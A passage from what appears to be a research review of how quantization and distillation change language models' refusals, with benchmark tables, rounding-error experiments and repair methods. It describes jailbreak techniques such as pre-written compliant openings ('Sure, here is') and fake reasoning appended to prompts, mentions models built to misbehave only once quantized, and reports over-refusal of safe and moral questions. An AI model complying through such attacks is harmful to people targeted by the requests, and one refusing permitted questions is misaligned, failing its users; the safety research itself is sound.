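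These increases in non-refusal overstate the increase in harm. Averaged over the eight models, refusals fell by 4.7 points according to an improved keyword search. After calibrating against human labels, Abbas and colleagues estimated that harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points, or 3.0 points with another judge in the calibration. A small model that fails to refuse may still produce nothing useful. The exact figures are uncertain because the calibration rests on only 100 labelled replies and the two annotators often disagreed. The original keyword search was much worse than the improved one. It found only a third of the refusals in the labelled AdvBench replies, partly because one family of models wrote words such as "can't" with a curly apostrophe, while the search looked for a straight one.

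Relative changes can also make a loss look larger than it is. Twagirayezu and Mitra report that 4-bit GPTQ reduced the refusal rate of Meditron-7B, a medical model, by 28.3%, but this was a fall from 10.2% to 7.3% of requests, or about 3 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell by 17.8% in relative terms. This was at most about 13 points, since no model in the study refused more than 74.9% of requests at full precision. The figures for both models are approximate because the classifier relied on keywords.

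In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) examined 66 quantized versions of four models and found no method that was consistently safest. The ranking of methods can reverse between models, as the table shows for two of the four. It gives the share of replies to 1,067 difficult prompts that a judge labelled safe, whether or not they were refusals.

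| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit QuIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2-bit AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| 2-bit QuIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded, kept Llama's safety intact but was the worst 4-bit method for Mistral. AWQ was the best 4-bit method for Mistral but lowered Llama's safety score by nearly 4 points. The judge agreed with human evaluators on 92% of replies, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain most of these differences.

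*Q-resafe* (2025) tested quantization-aware training alongside methods that compress a finished model, and both approaches weakened safety, according to Twagirayezu and Mitra. The study also proposes a method for repairing the damage.

### Copies that refuse more

Some 4-bit copies refuse more often than their originals. Kaya's copy of Llama 3.2 3B, made with ordinary 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization, complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. Compliance on these prompts also fell when scored by a second judge. On SORRY-Bench, which uses no jailbreaks, compliance fell by 5.0 points.

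Compression seems to have made the model more likely to refuse requests written in an unusual style, whether or not they were harmful, rather than better at recognizing harm. When Kaya tested benign requests written in the style of jailbreaks, the original model refused 9.5% of them and the 4-bit copy refused 5.7 percentage points more. Refusals of the plain safe requests in XSTest hardly changed.

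The same format had different effects on other models. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B refused benign requests written in jailbreak style 8.6 percentage points less often, with no significant change in harmful compliance. The copy of Qwen2.5-3B complied more often when Kaya had already written the opening of a compliant reply, but not when the model generated its own opening. An average over these three models would hide these differences. Kaya also disturbed the weights by equal amounts in other patterns and concluded that the exact pattern of rounding errors determined the direction of the shifts.

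Among the 4-bit formats, Q4_K_M has the best record. Kaya found no significant shift with it in either model tested, Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5-3B. Counting Kadadekar's audit, seven different models have shown no judged change of more than about 3 points. The format's larger size does not fully explain this, because a round-to-nearest copy of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5.00 bits per weight as Kaya's Q4_K_M files did shift, by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M still changed 11.5% to 15.8% of individual labels, but in both directions. Kadadekar also rejected one copy, and seven models are too few to conclude that the format is safe in general.

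### Two and three bits

Quantization weakens refusal more often below 4 bits. Kadadekar rejected three of the six Q2_K copies, and the judged refusal rate changed by up to 16.4 points. But a low bit count does not always weaken refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues found that a 2-bit AQLM copy of Llama 3.1 8B gave almost as many safe replies as the 4-bit AWQ copy. AQLM encodes several weights together by choosing from a stored list of patterns, which preserves more information at very low precision than rounding each weight separately.

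Quantizing a model to 2 bits often damages its replies in general, not just its refusals. Human evaluators labelled 7.4% of the original Llama's replies unsafe, compared with 13.5% for a 2-bit QuIP# copy. The share of replies that were gibberish or repetition also rose, from 0.7% to 6.3%.

Low precision can also weaken a model's resistance to misuse of the chat format. *Quantization Breaks the Format* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested GGUF copies with forced openings like Kaya's. According to Kaya, the failures at 2 bits occurred mostly in the smallest models.

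### Larger models and models released in 4 bits

Park and colleagues' results fit the common idea that larger models tolerate rounding better because they have more spare capacity. *MOMAT* (2026) makes this argument from two models. After quantization, the 7-billion-parameter model's harmful compliance rose by 4.4 points on AdvBench and 3.0 points on a second test set. The 13-billion-parameter model's fell by 0.7 and 2.0 points. Two models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences. Within the SmolLM2 family, however, the losses Abbas and colleagues found grew with size, from 4.0 points at 135 million parameters to 18.5 at 1.7 billion, although the smallest model may have had fewer refusals to lose.

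Very few refusal tests cover weight-quantized models with more than 70 billion parameters. Researchers have mostly tested compressed models of this size for other abilities. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) tests how well Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B handle long texts. Kharinaev and colleagues list two studies from 2024 that included Llama 2 70B and Qwen 72B. Both used multiple-choice questions on topics such as truthfulness and bias, which a model can answer correctly and still comply with a harmful request.

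The closest evidence comes from compressing the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens while generating text. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* tested this compression in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. At low precision, refusals could drop sharply while ordinary text prediction stayed almost normal. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. These results make it risky to assume that large models are safe from compression, but they do not measure the effect of rounding the weights.

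Some developers now release their models in low precision from the start. According to Kapelinski and Kreutz, OpenAI's gpt-oss models store their largest sets of weights in a 4-bit format, and Moonshot AI measured all its published benchmark results for Kimi K2 Thinking at 4-bit precision. A safety test of such a model's released weights already includes the effects of rounding. The HarmBench result that Neuwinger and colleagues found for GPT-OSS-20B shows that a model released in 4 bits can refuse very reliably. Finding out whether it would have refused differently at 16 bits would require a matching higher-precision version. If someone compresses the released model again, the new copy needs to be compared with the developer's 4-bit release.

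## Why does quantization change refusal in one copy and not in another?

Two 4-bit copies of the same model can refuse at different rates. Under the size hypothesis, refusal is fragile, so any disturbance of the weights as large as 4-bit rounding will weaken it. Copies would then differ because some formats disturb the weights more than others and some models refuse less firmly before quantization. Under the pattern hypothesis, the result depends on which weights the rounding raises and which it lowers, so two equally large sets of errors could have different effects.

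Some earlier work supports the size hypothesis. *Accuracy is not all you need* found that compression changes many individual answers while overall accuracy stays level, and that adding random noise to the weights does the same. Noise can weaken refusal even if it is equally likely to reverse a refusal or a compliant reply. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and noise reverses a tenth of its refusals and a tenth of its compliant replies. Nine refusals become compliance and one compliant reply becomes a refusal, so harmful compliance rises by 8 points. However, Peng and colleagues (2024), whose work Kaya summarizes, found that random changes to the weights leave a model's average safety intact up to a certain size.

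### Two shifts in opposite directions

To separate the hypotheses, Kaya first needed shifts large enough to study. Two turned up in ordinary round-to-nearest copies with 4.5 bits per weight.

One was the rise in harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B when Kaya had already written the opening of the reply. The rise was 6.2 points by the first judge's labels, 11.0 by those of a second judge, Llama Guard 3, and 19.4 by the human labels, with a wide 95% interval of 6.0 to 33.4. Of the first judge's labels that changed, 68 moved towards harm and 33 away from it. The size of the rise is uncertain, but all three estimates show an increase.

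Quantization had the opposite effect on Llama-3.2-3B. When the model wrote its own opening, it complied with held-out jailbreak prompts 10.3 percentage points less often. Of the labels that changed, 54 moved towards refusal and 13 towards compliance. *Compressed but Compromised?* also found that quantization down to 4 bits made models more resistant to jailbreaks. However, the quantized Llama copy also refused more benign requests written in the same style, so greater resistance to jailbreaks does not necessarily mean an improvement in safety.

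Each model's refusal behaviour shifted in only one of the two settings. When Kaya started Llama's replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", Llama's shift shrank to 1.3 points, well within what chance could produce. Testing a copy in only one setting could therefore have missed a shift that appeared in the other.

Overall damage to the model does not explain the shifts in refusal. In Kaya's log-probability check on the 4-bit copies, the average loss in log-probability per token was 0.144 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.038 for Llama-3.2-3B, yet Llama-3.2-3B had the larger shift on jailbreak prompts. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, damaged Qwen2.5-3B more, with a loss of 0.265, but barely changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

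### Rearranging the rounding errors

The main experiment changes the errors while keeping their size. For each matrix of weights W, Kaya computed the rounding error

E = Q(W) − W,

where Q(W) contains the weights recovered from the 4-bit copy. Kaya then made several full-precision versions of the model, each with a different error added to its original weights:

- The mirror image, W − E, moves every weight by the same amount as rounding does, but in the opposite direction.
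- Three shuffled versions keep the same errors but assign them to other weights in the same group.
- Three Gaussian versions replace the errors with random noise, scaled so that each row of the matrix has the same total error.
- Scaled versions, W + aE, use half or twice the real error.

The six weights used earlier to explain rounding show how this works:

| Original | Rounded | Mirror image | One possible shuffle | Half error |
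|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.44 | −0.42 |
| −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.115 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.245 |
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

If only size matters, the mirror image and the random versions should move a model in the same direction as its real 4-bit copy. The next table shows the change in harmful compliance for Qwen2.5-3B with the reply already begun, and in compliance for Llama-3.2-3B on the jailbreak prompts.

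| Version | Qwen2.5-3B (points) | Llama-3.2-3B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The random versions moved the models in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated shift, and enlarging the error made the shift larger. Kaya also added the real error to the full-precision weights and again found both shifts, so the software that runs 4-bit models was not the cause.

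Applying half the real quantization error to Llama-3.2-3B lowered its compliance rate by 5.8 percentage points but changed the log-probability per token by only 0.005. A quality check based on how well the copy predicts text would probably miss a change that small.

The evidence for the pattern hypothesis is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's three shuffled versions complied 4.8 points less often on average, nearly half the real shift, and Kaya estimates that up to a third of the shift does not reverse when the error is reversed. The MXFP4 copy of Llama also complied 16.0 points less often, although its errors were almost unrelated to those of the ordinary 4-bit copy (typical cosine similarity 0.07). Llama may therefore have a general tendency to refuse more after rounding. This tendency would not extend to every quantization method, since neither AWQ nor Q4_K_M produced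 a significant shift.

The study also covers only three models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and only two of them showed shifts that Kaya could examine in this way. Taken individually, neither mirror image differed significantly from the original model, although both differed clearly from the real copies. Kaya was the only human labeller and labelled only the replies with a supplied opening.

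Even so, the pattern hypothesis explains how two careful audits of the same model in the same nominal format can disagree, because they may have tested copies with different errors. The effects of quantization on ordinary text are more predictable. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues compared quantization methods on four models with up to 70 billion parameters. The methods usually handled the same passages badly, with an average correlation of 0.82. For refusal, however, a result from one method is a poor guide to another. Attackers can also exploit the dependence on rounding by building models that behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantized.

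### Weakly held refusals

Some refusals are easier to reverse than others. *QuantiBias* (2026) explains this with margins. Suppose that a model refuses when the score of a refusing continuation exceeds that of a compliant one by some margin m. Quantization disturbs the scores, but the reply stays the same until the disturbance is larger than the margin. If the disturbance is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the probability that the decision flips is

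P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin equal to σ flips about 16% of the time. With a margin of 3σ, it flips about once in 740 cases.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested this formula on reward models, which score replies during training. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the decisions that flipped had an original margin below 2σ. The formula was less accurate for language models used as judges. For 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, including some with margins of 3σ to 5σ.

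Razan and Shivam's *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (2026) makes a similar comparison for refusal. According to Kaya, it uses the margin on the first token of the reply to compare random weight noise with real 4-bit errors. The refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the full-precision model, but the noise model again predicted too few flips. Kaya also cites a study of sixteen models by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), which found that quantization systematically shrinks margins as well as adding noise to them. This shrinking could account for some of the extra flips.

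Margins may also explain why refusals sometimes collapse suddenly. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) argues that if one layer determines whether a model refuses, most refusals will have similar margins and fail at about the same level of noise. If several layers contribute independently, the margins vary more and refusals fail gradually. The argument is about compressing the key-value cache and treats refusal as a simple linear decision, so it is at best a rough guide to the effects of rounding weights.

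A small margin shows that a refusal is at risk, but not whether the overall refusal rate will fall. Llama-3.2-3B had many jailbreak prompts close to the boundary, and most of those that changed moved towards refusal.

### What happens inside the model

Quantization barely changed the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 or higher between the directions before and after 8-bit or AWQ quantization. After pruning, which compresses a model by setting some weights to zero, the similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. Damage to the direction therefore seems unlikely to explain weaker refusal in a quantized copy, so a tester probably can't check for that damage instead of sending the copy harmful requests.

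Chhabra and Khalili concluded that quantized models stay safe because they keep this direction, but they measured attack success only in the original and pruned models, not in the quantized ones. Kadadekar's results contradict their conclusion. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, including the copies of Llama 3.2 1B whose measured refusals had fallen by more than 60 points.

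A model can keep its refusal direction and still refuse less, because refusal also depends on how far a request's activation lies along that direction. Kaya measured this position just before the reply. In 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B it shifted away from refusal, as expected, and in the mirror-image version it shifted slightly towards refusal. But in MXFP4 and one Gaussian version it shifted away from refusal nearly as much as in the ordinary 4-bit copy, and the model did not become more compliant. Across 15 versions, the link between this shift and the change in behaviour was not statistically significant. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weak link across 14 versions (p = 0.047), yet the version with twice the real quantization error shifted away from refusal even though it refused most.

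Kadadekar also examined individual neurons. In each layer, the probe selected the 5% whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These "safety-associated" neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, far more than chance would produce. But this difference appeared both in copies that kept their refusals and in copies that lost them, so it could not identify which copies had failed. Changes in the model's confidence and in the uncertainty of its first token could not identify them either.

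The wording of refusals was more informative. In the failing copies, refusals became longer and began in more varied ways. Kadadekar combined four such features into a score that flagged all ten copies of concern and placed 23 of the 45 comparisons in a low-risk group. The weights and cut-offs came from the same 45 comparisons, so other models may need different ones. The score also saves little work, because a tester needs the copy's replies to harmful requests to calculate it and could use those replies to check directly whether the copy refused.

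One internal measure has been more successful at predicting changes in refusal, though for cache compression rather than weight quantization. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* reports that the collapse of refusals depends on whether the channels that carry refusal overlap with those that hold unusually large activations. A channel is one position in the list of numbers that makes up an activation. Large values force a quantizer to space its levels more widely, so the overlap is a plausible cause of the damage. Rounding weights produces different errors, so the measure may not predict their effects.

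### Choosing another copy or repairing one

Kaya's results suggest an easy first remedy: quantize the model again with a different method and test the new copy. AWQ and Q4_K_M both avoided the shift seen in Llama-3.2-3B, but only Q4_K_M avoided the one in Qwen2.5-3B, whose harmful compliance still rose by 4.8 points with AWQ.

*Q-resafe* instead repairs a copy after quantization. The original model and the copy both answer a set of prompts. Preference training then uses the original's answer as the better one in each pair and the copy's as the worse one. To limit the changes, the method updates only the weights with the highest values of

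I(w) = |w × ∂L/∂w|, with L = −log p(reply | prompt).

The score is a rough estimate of how much L would change if the weight w were set to zero. The method averages each weight's score over the prompts and, by default, selects the 60% of weights with the highest averages. It trains a correction for these weights, rounds the correction to the copy's precision and adds it. It recalculates the scores every 1,000 steps.

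For a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the result depended strongly on how many weights the method could change:

| Share of weights updated | Harmful compliance | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

The original model's harmful compliance rate was 0.3%. Updating the top fifth of the weights removed most of the added harm, but getting close to the original rate required updating more than half of them, so the repair is not confined to a small set of safety weights. Selecting weights mainly saves computing time. On one copy, preference training without the selection also reached 2.4% harmful compliance, but took 3.8 GPU hours instead of 1.2. The two benchmarks of general usefulness used here, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, do not measure over-refusal, so a repaired copy could refuse more benign requests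 without lowering its scores.

A version of the repair for AWQ needs no training. It keeps the selected weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. At a sampling temperature of 0.95, harmful compliance was 29.8% for the original Llama 2, 37.1% for the AWQ copy and 30.6% for the repaired copy. If this version also selects 60% of the weights, the repaired copy averages 11.2 bits per weight and loses most of the memory savings from quantization.

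The choice of calibration data can matter more than the number of bits. *Q-resafe* tested three quantization methods that also train the model on example conversations, ten at a time. The 4-bit copies of Llama 2 complied with 16.9% to 42.3% of harmful requests when the examples were harmless, and with 71.2% to 85.3% when they contained harmful instructions and answers. With the harmful examples, the 8-bit copies complied almost as often, at 65.4% to 83.2%, so the training probably caused most of the damage. Ordinary AWQ and GPTQ use calibration text only to guide the rounding, not to train the model.

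The result of the repair also depended on the data used. Llama 2's harmful compliance ended up 1.5 points above the original model's when the repair used harmless examples, and 13.6 points above when it used harmful ones.

Other researchers try to preserve refusals during quantization. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, argue that optimizing only for low perplexity can produce a copy that predicts text well but is no longer safe. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines quantization with a new round of safety alignment. Kadadekar cites both approaches but did not test either on the copies that had lost their refusals.

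## Does a distilled student keep or inherit refusals?

Distillation trains a student on a teacher's outputs, which can change its behaviour much more than quantization, which rounds a finished model's weights without training it. Chat models that already refuse harmful requests often refuse fewer of them after being distilled for another ability. The size of the loss varies widely with the model, the training format and the test. A student can also learn refusals from a teacher, but normally only if the training data includes harmful prompts, and the wrong kind of reply to those prompts can make the student less safe.

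### Four ways to train a student

In the classic method, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. At each position in a training text, both models give every possible next token a probability. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, train their students to minimize

L = (1 − a) × L_CE + a × L_KL.

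The first part, cross-entropy, is −log q(w), where w is the next token in a reference answer and q(w) is the probability that the student gives it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p:

L_KL = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over all tokens v.

The weight a sets the balance between the two, and Budathoki and colleagues set it to 0.5.

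Suppose a reply can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The teacher gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. The student therefore learns how likely the teacher was to choose each word, which a written reply would not show.

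To train a student on written responses, the developer sends prompts to the teacher, collects the replies and trains the student to reproduce them, with cross-entropy as the only loss. This requires only the teacher's text, so it works even when a company sells access to a model without revealing its probabilities.

Training on reasoning traces is the same procedure, except that each example contains the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answer. The student therefore learns to write out its reasoning before it answers.

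In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own replies and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token in them, so the student can learn from its own mistakes. This method often uses reverse KL, which swaps p and q in the formula above. In the example, reverse KL is about 0.31, mostly because the student gives "Sure" four times the teacher's probability. Reverse KL heavily penalizes replies to which the teacher gives low probability, so it pushes the student towards one kind of reply.

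### Why a missing refusal gets no direct signal

All four methods minimize an average over the training prompts:

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(xᵢ, θ),

where θ stands for the student's weights and ℓ(xᵢ, θ) is the loss on prompt xᵢ. If none of the N prompts asks for a fake invoice, no term in the sum depends on how the teacher would answer that request. A developer could replace the teacher with one that writes fake invoices but gives the same outputs on every training prompt. The loss would be the same, and so would the finished student.

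The student's response to the invoice request can still change even if the student inherits none of the teacher's refusals. Training on ordinary instructions can weaken the refusals a student already has, as it did in the chat models trained further on Alpaca.

### Chat models distilled on ordinary instructions

Budathoki and colleagues tested this with students that already refused. In each of three model families, they distilled a chat model with 7 to 9 billion parameters into one with 2 to 3 billion, using about 11,400 ordinary instructions and answers from the Dolly dataset. They trained some students on these examples in the family's chat template and others on the examples as plain text. They then ran the safety tests on all students in the chat template. The table shows the students' harmful compliance.

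| Student | Test | Before distillation | After plain-text training | After chat-template training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

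Training in the chat template raised harmful compliance in all six comparisons. Each comparison is between a student and itself before distillation, so this is good evidence that the training weakened existing refusals.

The plain-text figure for Llama on HarmBench is doubtful because when Budathoki and colleagues used reverse KL instead, harmful compliance was 12.6%, almost the same as before distillation. The increases after chat-template training were more consistent. With reverse KL, harmful compliance still reached 26.6% for Llama on HarmBench and 41.3% for Gemma on SORRY-Bench.

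Plain-text training has two drawbacks as a remedy for lost refusals. First, the students learned less of the task. Gemma's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 22.4 to 23.6, compared with 30.2 after chat-template training. Second, testing in the chat template missed some of the lost refusals. When SORRY-Bench requests arrived as plain text, the original Gemma complied with 19.9% of them and the student with plain-text training complied with 41.0%. The Qwen student with plain-text training complied with 57.7%, the highest rate of the three Qwen versions, compared with 44.9% for the original. A program that drops the chat template could therefore expose a loss that the standard test missed.

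Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the damage. They base this on runs where the teacher and student read the same examples in different formats. The next table shows the change in harmful compliance in percentage points.

| Who used the chat template | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +3.1 | +17.6 |
| Teacher only | +0.9 | −0.7 |
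| Student only | +2.3 | +1.3 |
| Both | +35.3 | +27.6 |

These results do not support that conclusion. Giving only the student the chat template raised harmful compliance by about 1 to 2 points, and the large increases came when both models used it. Perhaps mismatched formats kept the student from learning much, because the teacher's probabilities conflicted with the reference answers. Task scores for the mismatched students would test this.

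Much of the apparent damage from distillation may come from further training on helpful answers rather than from the teacher. Gemma reached 53.2% on SORRY-Bench after ordinary fine-tuning on the same chat-formatted examples without a teacher, slightly above its result after distillation. Some of the paper's other fine-tuning figures conflict or seem to mix fractions with percentages, but this one is the same wherever it appears.

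The refusal direction also changed, with a cosine similarity to the original of only 0.53 to 0.75 after chat-template training, compared with at least 0.97 after plain-text training. In Kadadekar's quantized copies, refusals collapsed but the direction stayed almost the same. Some of the change in the students may have little to do with refusal, because the harmless prompts used to compute the direction came from Dolly, the dataset the students had trained on.

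### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In January 2025, DeepSeek released six students, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, of its reasoning model R1. Outsiders did not run the training, so they have to compare each finished student with the model they think it started from.

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter student, its starting point, Llama 3.3 70B, and its teacher, R1. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged each model's replies to be safe.

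| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench: 5,694 requests that violate laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| MITRE: 377 requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Code interpreter: 500 requests to misuse a tool that runs code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing: 200 conversations with a simulated victim | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than Llama on all four tests, so it had not kept all of Llama's refusals. On AirBench and the code test, it was also less safe than its teacher, R1, so it had not fully acquired R1's refusals either. R1 itself did poorly on cyberattacks, so it had few refusals there for the student to inherit.

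The student fully or partly refused 5.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 3.2% for Llama, so it had not simply become more willing to answer everything. On AirBench, it did better than Llama on hateful and toxic content but more than 20 points worse in some other categories, including security risks. The R1 models, including the student, usually refused only when their written reasoning had identified the request as unsafe, while the ordinary chat models refused immediately.

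Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared more of the R1 students with their counterparts and also found a general loss of safety, although the students based on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B resisted one type of attack better than their counterparts. The most striking loss was in the 70B student, whose harmful compliance on AdvBench was 58.6%, compared with 7.9% for the Llama model. Both figures come from tests in which the attacker ended the prompt with text imitating a model's reasoning in favour of answering, so they do not measure how often either model complies with a plain request.

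The scoring may also have widened the gap. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contained harmful material, so a reasoning student had two places to fail and an ordinary chat model had only one. They also named Llama 3.1 as the 70B student's starting point, while Zhou and colleagues named Llama 3.3, so the two comparisons use different baselines.

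A Chinese-language study seems to point the other way. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared all six students with the chat models they took to be the starting points. Average harmful compliance on risky questions fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, but the refusal rate also fell, from 60.7% to 59.4%, and the share of responsible replies fell from 55.6% to 50.7%. Harmful compliance and refusals can both fall because some replies are neither.

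Two small mathematics models account for almost 90% of the net fall in harmful replies. Before distillation, they gave harmful replies to 15.8% and 7.1% of the questions. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models gave none, but the students of those sizes gave harmful replies to 1.3% and 0.9%. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had 463 questions, so these increases amount to only about six and four replies. Models that were unsafe to begin with had more room to improve, so a lower average does not show that distillation preserved refusals.

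Even the small increases in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students are hard to interpret. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek trained both from base models that had not gone through chat training. If so, the students had no learned refusals to lose, and comparing them with the chat models shows only how they differ from models a user might have chosen instead.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, looked at a wider range of behaviour in models with up to 14 billion parameters. On adversarial harmful prompts, the share of safe replies fell from 80% for the chat models to 20% for the distilled students. Other results were mixed:

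| Measure | Chat models | Distilled students |
|---|---|---|
| Private details revealed, after examples of refusing to reveal them | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Private details revealed, after examples of revealing them | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Stereotyped replies with neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Refusals to answer ordinary moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Refusals of questions about events after the models' training | 24.5% | 8.2% |

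The distilled students protected private information better but gave more stereotyped replies. They refused far more moral questions they should have answered and far fewer questions about events they could not have known about.

Whether a student refuses probably depends more on its training examples and starting model than on whether the developer calls the process distillation. Kini and colleagues also tested models trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, which is close to how DeepSeek made its students. When given examples of refusing, those models revealed private details in 82.7% of cases, compared with 5.1% for the distilled students.

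These studies show that an R1 student is often less safe than a chat model of similar size, but not how much of the difference distillation caused. Closing the gap seems to take fairly little further training. After the students in the Chinese-language study were trained on about 50,000 more safety and reasoning examples, their average refusal rate rose to 66.9% and harmful compliance fell to 1.6%, with little change in most reasoning scores.

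### Teaching refusals directly

If students lose refusals because their training data contain none, one possible remedy is to add a safe teacher's replies to harmful prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with OpenAI's o1-mini in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They collected o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three chat models to reproduce them. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages. The teacher gave harmful replies to only 3.1% of these prompts.

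| Student | Before training | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on all the replies made Gemma and Qwen less safe, and this happened again when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds. Llama's small increase could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.73).

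One likely reason is that many of o1-mini's replies were not refusals. A judge model classed 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" replies, such as careful accounts of controversial history or cautious responses to unsafe role-play. The student was trained only on the finished replies, without the teacher's reasoning about how much it could safely say. It may therefore have learned to answer such prompts at length without learning the limits of a safe answer.

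Training on simple refusals alone gave better results for all three students, and harmful compliance in Llama and Qwen fell below its original level. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the filter also removed more than 40% of the examples. Removing the same number of examples at random would show how much of the benefit came from training on less data.

Gains in ability may explain part of Qwen's result. Before training, 87% of its replies in Swahili were irrelevant or incoherent. After training, such replies decreased and harmful ones increased by about as much. The model may have been unable rather than unwilling to answer those requests before training.

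Short refusals have a cost that tests on harmful prompts cannot detect. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, measured it in Qwen3 reasoning models. Training on direct refusals without reasoning made the smallest model safer, but it then refused 83.6% of XSTest's safe prompts. Lee and colleagues propose that the student write its own safety examples instead:

1. They add an instruction to each harmful prompt, telling the student that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse.
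2. The student writes its reasoning and a reply. It also answers benign prompts, without the added instruction.
3. A separate safety model discards unsafe responses.
4. The student trains on the remaining responses, with the added instruction removed.

The table compares this method with others on Qwen3-0.6B. Larger models wrote the examples for SafeChain and STAR-1.

| Training | Harmful replies, HarmBench | Safe prompts refused, XSTest | Average reasoning score |
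|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 5.2% | 45.0 |
| Direct refusals | 43.9% | 83.6% | 40.6 |
| SafeChain | 58.6% | 0.0% | 39.9 |
| STAR-1 | 56.6% | 22.4% | 41.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 40.4% | 6.4% | 44.0 |

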